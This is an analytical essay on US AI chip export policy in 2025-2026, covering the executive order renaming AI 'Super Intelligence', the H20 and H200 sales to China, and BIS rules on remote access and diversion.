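In the autumn of 2026 the government suddenly began to talk as if superintelligence had arrived. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump promised to "officially" rename artificial intelligence, saying the existing name made the technology seem "fake" (Lee, 2026, *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*). The same day, a State Department official emailed staff in the bureau that handles international organisations, telling them to change every reference to artificial intelligence in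 their documents and positions to "Super Intelligence".

Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an executive order on the name, while the companies signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). At the event, Vice President Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

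Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that is far better than the best people in almost every field. If Trump had meant that, the order would amount to an official finding that the most important premise of the critical-window argument had come true, and it would be hard to maintain that his administration had abandoned the argument.

In its operative text, the White House's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Wiley explains that the order gives the term Congress's existing definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or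 decisions affecting real or virtual environments, to meet objectives that people have defined. A spam filter plausibly qualifies. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026) calls the immediate change "linguistic" and notes that the new term covers the same technologies.

The definition includes spam filters, so it cannot contain a claim about how capable AI is or when it will surpass people. The title comes closest, since inaugurating an era implies that something new has begun. Stanciuc reported that the White House, in the accompanying fact sheet, objected to the old name because it implied the tools merely copy human thinking. That objection is an opinion about the technology, but someone could share it while expecting AGI in 2027, in 2050 or never.

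The reported motives had more to do with image. Trump wanted a name that didn't sound fake, and Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

Agencies also seem to have carried out the order as a change of label. In October the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The Commerce Department's National AI Center, a gateway for technology exports, became the National SI Center, though its web page still had a picture labelled with the old name (International Trade Administration, 2026, *National SI Center*). BIS used the new term for ordinary AI chips when it announced its November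 rule.

The White House's websites are the most revealing because they can be compared with the Action Plan. In July 2025 the Action Plan said that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global AI standards. The White House site *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* now has almost the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "security" benefits in place of military ones. A newer White House site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists the July 2025 export order under the heading "The American SI Stack".

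That newer site opens with the words "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." Out of context, this could be Sullivan or Buchanan in January 2025, warning that a decisive technology was close and that China might get there first. But the next lines repeat the Action Plan's claim about the largest ecosystem, so this is still a theory of winning through adoption, in vocabulary borrowed from people who believe in take-offs. (Sacks had used "godlike superintelligence" in August 2025 as the name of the thing that was not happening.)

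The new wording therefore cannot show that the administration came to accept short timelines. It has also made later statements harder to interpret, because an official who warns that China is close to superintelligence may mean a machine that outthinks every human expert or just that Chinese chatbots are getting better.

Trump has occasionally used the word as more than a label. On 4 December 2026 he called it "a much more accurate term", but said the technology "might be too super" at times and urged some care (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He seems to have meant that the systems are very powerful and perhaps dangerous. He did not mention a date or a rival, or draw any conclusion about chips.

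The order leaves room for a substantive claim later. It gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Nothing changes if the law only swaps one name for the other, but if it reserves the term for systems that outperform human experts, officials will have to decide whether any such system exists. They will also find it much harder to write about the race without saying how close they think such a system is.

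## Second reading: the argument was inverted into a reason to sell

An official can believe that the American lead will not last long and still want to sell. If Chinese companies will soon make chips good enough to replace American ones, the best time to win customers is now, while the American product is clearly better. On this reading, the Trump administration agreed with Biden's officials that the lead would be brief but drew the opposite conclusion about exports.

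Several officials argued along these lines on 15 July 2025 to defend a decision to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own" chips but still relied on American ones, according to Quartz. He wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips", according to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, warned against handing the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the sales to grow and then compete with American companies worldwide, Wccftech reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared a "digital Belt and Road", named after China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

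All three men said the American lead in chips might not last, and gave that as a reason to sell before it ended. Jake Sullivan and other Biden officials had worried instead about the lead in AI itself, and about what AI might soon be able to do.

### Two arguments from a temporary lead

The inverted argument, which no official set out in full, has the same structure as the critical-window argument but a different premise at each step.

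| | Critical-window argument | Inverted argument |
|---|---|---|
| What may come soon | AI that could decide a military or economic contest | Chinese chips good enough to replace American ones |
| Why the lead matters | The leader at that time gains large or lasting advantages | The supplier whose technology developers already use will keep them |
| What chips do | They largely determine who leads in AI | They tie developers to the seller's technology |
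| Why policy can work in time | Restrictions slow a rival quickly enough | Sales create habits, and take customers from rivals, quickly enough |
| Conclusion | Restrict now, despite the lost sales | Sell now, despite the help to buyers |

The third premise reverses the conclusion. Biden's officials thought a chip mainly made its buyer more powerful, while Lutnick thought it made the buyer dependent. The same chip does both. An Nvidia chip in Beijing, for example, trains Chinese models and keeps Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's products.

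These effects arrive at different times. The buyer benefits as soon as the chip is running, whereas the seller's strategic benefit comes later, when a good Chinese alternative exists and the buyer decides not to switch. Two dates therefore matter most. Let D be the year in which decisive AI arrives, and H the year in which Chinese chipmakers can meet their country's needs without American chips:

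If D comes before H, restrictions leave China short of chips when it matters most.

If D comes after H, the restrictions have stopped working by then, and American companies may have lost the customers for good.

Suppose H is 2030. Someone who expects decisive AI in 2027 should restrict sales, while someone who expects it in 2035 has a much better case for selling. The policy may also change H, since Sacks thought sales would slow Huawei down. But if restrictions brought H forward to 2029, that would make little difference to a contest decided in 2027.

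This is a simplification, because a developer short of chips until 2030 might still be behind in 2031. But it shows that someone can accept everything Lutnick said about dependence and still oppose the sales because they expect decisive AI sooner.

### Partners and China

Selling to India or the Emirates does not commit the United States to selling to China. An American company can run the data centre in a partner country, and Washington can negotiate security conditions with the government there. Washington has much less control over a data centre in Shanghai, and the customer may be helping an army that American forces are preparing to fight. Sriram Krishnan made this distinction in May 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still made it in November 2026, when it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" in a press release about stopping restricted users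 from renting chips abroad.

*Back to the Future*, a paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, described a strategy that would use restrictions on China to help American sales elsewhere. The United States would confine Huawei largely to its home market while American companies established themselves everywhere else. This makes some sense in the short run because Huawei can make only a limited number of chips, and Chinese developers will buy most of them if they cannot buy from Nvidia. If Nvidia can sell to China, Huawei has more chips left to sell in countries such as Malaysia.

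Sacks was concerned with the longer run, in which a large home market pays for Huawei's expansion. Both effects could be real, in which case selling to China would help Huawei's exports for a few years and hurt them later.

Inverting the argument is therefore fairly easy to defend for sales to partner countries, where the main risk of waiting is that another supplier gets the order. It is harder to defend for sales to China, which is a rival as well as a customer.

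### The H20 reversal

In late 2023, Nvidia introduced the H20, a chip that complied with the Biden administration's limits. Nvidia had reduced the chip's computing power, so it was poorly suited to training large models, but its fast memory made it good at inference, or running a finished model for users.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20 chips to China, and on 14 April it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supported the restriction and argued that Tencent had already used H20s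 in a facility for training a large model.

The restriction lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and on 14 July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

The officials who defended this the next day disagreed about which chips were safe to sell. Bessent said the H20 could go to China if Huawei and others already had an equivalent. Lutnick wanted to offer a chip slightly better than China could make, although only America's "fourth best". If the H20 is no better than Huawei's chips, selling it gives China more computing power but no better hardware, and Chinese developers have less reason to depend on it. A better chip makes both dependence and harm more likely. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything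 Chinese chipmakers could produce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

Lutnick could reply that dependence comes from software as well as speed. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software tools Nvidia has built up over many years, and the more code a Chinese company writes for CUDA, the harder it is to switch to Huawei's chips. This is what he meant when he said the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

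ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* treats keeping Chinese developers on CUDA as a separate argument from Sacks's argument about market share. Sales could deprive Huawei of customers even if those customers could still switch away later. Chinese developers could also keep using CUDA while their government paid Huawei to expand.

Chinese officials told technology companies to stop ordering H20s. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, linked the instruction to Lutnick's televised "addicted" remark, which Chinese leaders found insulting. Announcing the plan to make China dependent probably made it harder to carry out.

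In August Trump agreed to allow the sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Bessent still justified them in terms of influence, saying, "We do not want the standard to become Chinese" (Fortune, 2025).

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belonged to Nvidia's second-best line of AI chips, and less than five months earlier Lutnick had said that China would get the fourth best. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Trump excluded the newer Blackwell chips and the upcoming Rubin series, and the government's share rose to 25 percent.

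Officials saw the H200 as a compromise, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. They did not want to sell Blackwells, but thought selling nothing would help Huawei. They also believed Huawei already had comparable systems, including one that makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review of qualifying applications.

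A qualifying chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100, so it scores about 15,800 TPP. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- **Volume.** China and Macau together can receive no more than half the computing power that American customers have received from the same product since its launch.
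- **Supply.** The exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check samples from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
- **Use.** The chips must not go to military or intelligence users or to weapons programmes. The buyer must screen anyone who rents the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries.

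If American customers have received 1 million H200s, for example, China and Macau can have 500,000. The limit rises only when Americans buy more H200s, and they were already moving to Blackwell, so the limit might soon stop growing. But each product has a separate limit, so AMD's MI325X, which also qualifies, would have its own.

The government also planned to collect its share through the testing condition. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States for testing before going on to China, and they incur a 25 percent tariff on import. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to China directly from another country. It does the same for exports to a Chinese company's data centre outside China, so ByteDance has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

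BIS justified the change as necessary to maintain America's "technological superiority" and secure the national security benefits of leading in AI. It said the conditions would keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American ones. This is a weak standard, since China could gain a great deal and remain behind. The supply conditions address Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint in July that American start-ups were waiting for chips while Nvidia sold to China.

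The rule does not contain Lutnick's argument or mention Huawei, dependence or when advanced AI might arrive. Similarly, in January 2025 officials spoke to journalists about a critical window that did not appear in the regulation. In both cases, officials made the more ambitious argument in interviews.

The rule's design does not suit Lutnick's argument very well either. Staying one step ahead of China requires a limit that rises as Chinese chips improve, which Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale". BIS instead set fixed performance limits and admitted only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Once Huawei's chips outperform the H200, BIS would have to write a new rule to keep American chips attractive.

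In a second letter, in August 2025, Moolenaar's committee had proposed a real sliding scale, under which the US would sell China only chips marginally better than the best it could produce in commercial quantities and would cap China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Like Lutnick, the committee wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent, but it also took seriously the danger of giving them too many chips. BIS's cap is much looser in one respect, because it limits sales of each product but not the total.

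### What China bought

For months, almost no chips reached China. In July 2026 the American government was licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

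Sales then grew quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, several of which had received about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports.

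An H100 usually sells for roughly $33,000, so $2.4 billion would buy about 73,000 chips. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $20 billion, so Nvidia had presumably not yet recorded most of them as sales. The chips in Hong Kong have twelve times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland by default through 2027.

The Chinese government, rather than Washington, seems to have been the main obstacle to H200 sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Within days of Trump's announcement in December 2025, Sacks said that taking market share from Huawei had been part of the calculation, but that the Chinese government had "figured that out" and was rejecting the chips to support Huawei.

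Rhodium Group had expected something like this in July 2025. It pointed out that a sliding scale rewards China for making better chips, because each improvement gives Washington a reason to allow sales of better American ones. Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia for now while also supporting Huawei.

### Helping China at the wrong time

The most serious objection to applying the inverted argument to China is that, if computing power is what limits Chinese developers, selling them chips makes them stronger immediately, perhaps during the years that decide the contest. The objection also uses a premise that the administration never fully gave up, since the AI Action Plan called advanced computing power essential and favored denying it to adversaries.

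The reported licences were large enough for this to matter. In January 2025 BIS seems to have thought that the most advanced models of the time needed a cluster of about 120,000 H100s. A single Chinese company with 100,000 H200s would have nearly that much computing power.

Even chips that are bad at training can help China. Rhodium Group argued that sales of the H20 would relieve a second shortage, in the computing power needed to run AI throughout the Chinese economy, especially in manufacturing and logistics. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, was more concerned about China's military. It warned in *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025) that H20s would help the military adopt AI quickly while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

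Supporters of the sales have three main replies, which depend on timing in different ways.

One argument for selling is that older chips preserve a gap. The administration cited the H200's lag of about 18 months behind Nvidia's latest products. But a developer can partly make up for slower chips by buying more. According to the Institute for Progress, a Blackwell chip is about 1.5 times as fast as an H200 in training and five times as fast in inference. On those figures, a Chinese developer would need 150,000 H200s to match 100,000 Blackwells in training, but 500,000 in inference. It would also need more electricity, space and networking. The gap is therefore quite small for training, and training matters most if the fear is that China will build a decisive model first.

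Under the fixed limits in the January rule, the gap should widen as Nvidia releases better chips. This reply therefore depends on the decisive period coming late enough for the H200 to be badly outdated, which makes it much more convincing for 2030 than for 2026. Even in 2030, the gap may be smaller with the sales than without them.

Another reply is that the revenue pays for American research. Chipmakers had used a version of this argument against the Diffusion Rule, and Trump came close to it in December 2025, when he complained on Truth Social that Biden had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products and so slowed innovation (Trump, 2025). Bloomberg's analysts estimated that H200 sales in China could bring in $10 billion a year, and Nvidia was selling at nearly that rate in the autumn of 2026.

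But research spending takes years to produce a better chip, while the customer can use an H200 within weeks. This reply works only if decisive AI is at least one chip generation away, and probably more. It also assumes that Nvidia lacks money for research, which is hard to believe of a company worth $4.5 trillion when Trump made the decision.

The last reply is that denying China chips speeds up its own chipmaking. After the December decision, Nvidia said three years of "overbroad export controls" had "fueled America's foreign competitors". Huang was still making this argument a year later, warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). This is plausible because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives it money and practical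 experience.

Factories and software take years to improve, so this reply assumes that decisive AI will arrive after the extra Chinese chips do. It also assumes that the Chinese government would support its chipmakers less if Nvidia could sell freely. The week Trump approved H200 sales, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry.

All three replies are stronger if decisive AI arrives later. Lutnick and Sacks could be right that America has only a short time to win customers, but selling to China is a good use of that time only if AI does not become decisive too soon. They did not defend this assumption when they defended the sales. Sacks called AGI overhyped a few weeks after the H20 reversal, which makes his position consistent, but also closer to abandoning the critical-window argument than to inverting it.

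Some Republicans completely reject the argument for selling when the buyer is China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing with Huang on 3 December 2026 by saying the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He wanted to block advanced chips from going to China.

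### Magnets and money

Officials also gave reasons for the sales that were unrelated to dependence or a critical period. The day Lutnick talked about addicting Chinese developers, he also told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to Malay Mail (2025). China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Bessent called the H20 control a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. In June he had denied to Congress that there was a quid pro quo and cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was being tough.

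A week later Lutnick said Trump would let China buy the chips "if things are going well", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. This condition suits a bargaining tool but not a plan to create dependence, which would need reliable sales even when relations were bad. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought China had finally succeeded in making American security controls negotiable. He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales when Washington was willing to trade its restrictions away.

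Trump mostly talked about the economy. He said the H200 decision would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as Boak reported in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’* (2025). He also promised to keep America's lead in AI, but did not explain how the sales would help. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full sale price, the $2.4 billion of chips sold in the autumn of 2026 brought the government about $600 million. Bessent saw the earlier 15 percent arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

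A wish for magnets or revenue supports none of the three readings, because it does not depend on when AGI arrives. Likewise, if the administration limited H20 sales in April 2025 partly to gain leverage, that decision is weaker evidence that it still accepted the Biden officials' argument. The public statements do not show how much each motive mattered. Lutnick has linked the sales to magnets and revenue more directly than any other official, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for him if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December 2026 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

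## Third reading: the argument was kept in the controls that remained

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS also published three documents about keeping advanced computing power away from China. It formally rescinded the rule eighteen months later, in a regulation that also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. Both times, BIS relaxed its policy towards most of the world while taking a harder line on China.

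On this reading, the administration accepted the Biden officials' critical-window argument for denying chips to rivals and rejected only the country tiers, which also rationed chips to almost everyone else.

The administration clearly kept some controls, but its reasons are harder to show. This reading is right only if officials kept them partly because they thought decisive AI might be close, and not just to deny chips to the Chinese army or stop people from getting around an existing restriction.

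### The guidance of May 2025

The three documents, which Akin Gump listed at the time, dealt with Chinese AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and diversion. In all three, BIS explained how it interpreted existing rules.

The guidance on Chinese chips relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in making or shipping it. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed its Ascend chips with American software, or had a factory make them with American equipment, without the necessary licence. A Brazilian company that installed Ascend chips could therefore be breaking American law even if it had never dealt with an American. BIS at first wrote in its press release that using these chips anywhere in the world was a violation, then revised the release to warn of the risks instead.

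This probably did little to limit China's own computing power, since Chinese companies were going to use Huawei's chips at home regardless of BIS's position. It mainly made the chips riskier for buyers outside China. That fits a plan to win those buyers for Nvidia at least as well as it fits the critical-window argument.

The statement on training concerned American chips. A company needed a licence to supply them if it knew that they would train a model for a customer based in China or another embargoed country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This applied to a chipmaker selling to a foreign cloud company, and also to a cloud company that wanted to put chips it already owned to such a use. BIS wanted to close what it called the "IaaS loophole", TechRound reported. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out computing power.)

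The remaining controls were meant to prevent military harm, and their legal test also concerned military use. A cloud company in Singapore could still rent thousands of Nvidia chips to a Chinese start-up building a chatbot, as long as the cloud company had no reason to think that China's army or intelligence services would use the chatbot.

In its guidance on diversion, BIS listed warning signs for chip sellers, such as a buyer who cannot show that its data centre has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered. BIS wanted sellers to investigate before shipping, because chips are hard to recover once they reach a forbidden buyer.

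David Sacks was in Riyadh playing down the risk of diversion on the same day, so the guidance is useful evidence that others in the administration took that risk seriously. But it is weak evidence that they believed in a critical window, because all three documents would make just as much sense if AI were going to improve slowly for thirty years.

### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule without describing it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities including a stricter worldwide licence without tiers, an end to the exceptions for small orders, controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots, and separate deals with individual governments. The administration eventually combined deals in the Gulf with controls aimed mostly at Southeast Asia.

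In 2025 BIS announced plans to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and write a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad. It sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to White House reviewers on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Judging by BIS's 2025 description, that replacement would have been mainly about helping exports, whereas the one it eventually published in November is mainly about stopping Chinese companies from renting chips.

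In the meantime, companies had to follow regulations that BIS had partly disowned. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the May press release legally counted as a "rule". The answer matters because Congress has a special procedure for overturning rules.

There was also confusion about whether Chinese companies outside China still needed a licence to buy advanced chips. Since November 2023 they had needed one wherever they operated. The Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* recounts. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, a company could reasonably ask whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in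 its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the licence was still required.

This left a gap in which a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy a single advanced chip but could rent thousands of them from a local data centre. The gap came from BIS's own guidance. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position was sensible when remote computing mostly meant ordinary business software, but it made much less sense once customers could train large AI models on rented chips.

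### What BIS removed and what it kept

The new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. In the summary, BIS briefly explained the formal rescission, writing that nobody had ever enforced the Diffusion Rule and that it was now formalising the decision it had announced in May 2025. BIS did not repeat the earlier complaints there about innovation, paperwork and allies, and did not dispute the Biden administration's view of where AI was heading.

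The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement and the national limits on computing power. It also ended the special approvals for data-centre companies and the exception for small orders, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates returned to roughly their position since 2023, needing a licence but facing no general limit. Most of the former second tier, including Poland, Switzerland and India, could again buy chips without a licence.

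BIS also removed the controls on model weights, which fits poorly with this reading. Those controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they were the part of the Diffusion Rule that dealt most directly with the strongest AI. If a decisive model were close, its weights would be among the most valuable things an enemy could obtain. Developers already have commercial reasons to guard their weights, and export licensing doesn't prevent theft. Even so, someone who accepted the critical-window argument would have had good reason to keep this control while dropping the limits on chip exports to Poland.

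Morrison Foerster noted two things that BIS kept. One is the licence exception for private companies in the chip supply chain, which lets a packaging plant in Malaysia, for example, handle chips on their way to a customer. It does not cover companies based in an embargoed country or with a parent company there, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips because the new controls depend on it. If American jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan varied by destination country, BIS would have trouble controlling a shipment from Taiwan to a Norwegian data centre that serves Chinese customers. The administration now uses this worldwide authority mainly to find out who uses the chips remotely.

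### Renting chips to Chinese companies

BIS attached the licence requirement to the chip rather than simply reclassifying renting as an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to a "significant" amount of computing power. If the operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator needs the licence.

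Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries besides Macau in the embargoed group, including Russia, Iran and Cambodia. Chinese companies are by far the most important customers in that group.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. At 15,825 TPP for each H100, or about 48,000 for each of the newer chips in the CH++ estimate, that is:

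12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 48,000 = 250 newer chips

This is very little compared with what the largest models need. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second (15,825 ÷ 16). If the cluster achieves 40 percent of that in practice:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 330 million seconds, or more than ten years

A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could not train a frontier model in any useful amount of time. It might try to rent just under the limit at many separate data centres, but it would need about 158 of them to reach the 120,000 H100s that BIS seems to have thought a leading model required in early 2025. BIS has also made this harder by counting data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share work over a network as one system.

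The Diffusion Rule had set looser limits on renting out computing power. Buyers in allied countries only had to promise not to give outsiders enough of it to train one of the largest models. Under the November rule, a data centre in Germany may need a licence to rent a Chinese customer the equivalent of less than 1 percent of that early-2025 cluster. In this respect, the Trump administration has gone further than its predecessor in denying computing power to China.

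A data-centre operator outside the United States now has to find out:

- where each customer has its headquarters, and where its ultimate parent company does;
- whether a customer resells computing power, because indirect access counts;
- how much computing power companies from embargoed countries can use, including at linked sites;
- whether any of those companies are running commercial recommender systems, which are exempt;
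- whether any of this has changed since the chips arrived.

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 600 H100s to a Singaporean company and another 300 to a local reseller. The Singaporean company has a parent in Shenzhen, and the reseller's only client is another subsidiary of the same parent. The two rentals total 14.2 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence. It would miss this if it checked only the names on its contracts.

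The operator cannot avoid the control by building the chips into foreign equipment either. Export rules often exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value, but Morrison Foerster says this control has no such exemption. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions can cite them in reply.

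The exemption for recommender systems covers software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. ByteDance, for instance, could probably use far more than 758 H100s in Malaysia to decide what people see on TikTok. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". That is true while the chips are running recommender systems, but chips like the H100 can also train language models, and the operator may not be able to tell when a customer has switched to training them.

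The control doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. American officials can inspect a site in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia, which may be reason enough to treat it differently, but a Chinese developer gets the same computing power from either.

### Five countries instead of 120

BIS also imposed a new licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. All five had been among the roughly 120 countries in the Diffusion Rule's second tier. The new requirement covers fewer countries but is stricter in some ways.

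| | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries affected | About 120 in the second tier | Five, besides those that had needed licences since 2023 |
| Grounds | Measures against diversion and a suitable "ecosystem" | Risk of diversion |
| National quantity limit | 790 million TPP through 2027, by default | None |
| Small orders | No licence for up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year | Exception removed |
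| American cloud companies | Special approval, with a limit on the share in each country | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Cloud companies from close allies | Could apply for a similar approval | Licence required |

The loss of the small-order exception mostly affects local buyers. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Thai university could have bought 1,000 H100s without a licence. Now it generally needs a licence to buy even one. An American cloud company, however, could install 200,000 H100s in Malaysia, four times the old default limit for the whole country, without a licence if its suppliers file their reports and it does not rent too many of the chips to Chinese companies.

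The exclusion for American companies follows the approach Sriram Krishnan and Howard Lutnick described in 2025, when they argued that the operator matters more than the country. It is a reasonable answer to diversion, because American prosecutors can reach a company in Seattle more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage, and Gayed, who writes for investors, welcomed it for favouring them over foreign competitors in fast-growing cloud markets.

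BIS tightened the checks on chip factories for similar reasons. It presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. It now allows fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. Without this change, a Chinese company might set up a design firm in Malaysia and order its own chips from Taiwan.

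The alliance objection to the tiers was that ranking friendly countries insulted them. That objection is much weaker now that the list is down to five countries. BIS also has a clearer reason for choosing these countries than it gave Poland. A government told it has a diversion problem can at least inspect its data centres and prosecute smugglers, whereas Polish ministers could not find out what they were supposed to fix.

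But the objection remains. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Trump designated Brazil a major non-NATO ally in 2019. Close allies also have a new grievance, because a German or Japanese cloud company building in Singapore needs a licence that its American competitor does not. The Diffusion Rule had treated American and allied companies more alike.

The secretary of commerce can also add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, so the Polish complaint about unpredictability applies again. A local company that waits for a licence while an American competitor builds nearby may also consider buying from Huawei, although the guidance of May 2025 makes that legally risky.

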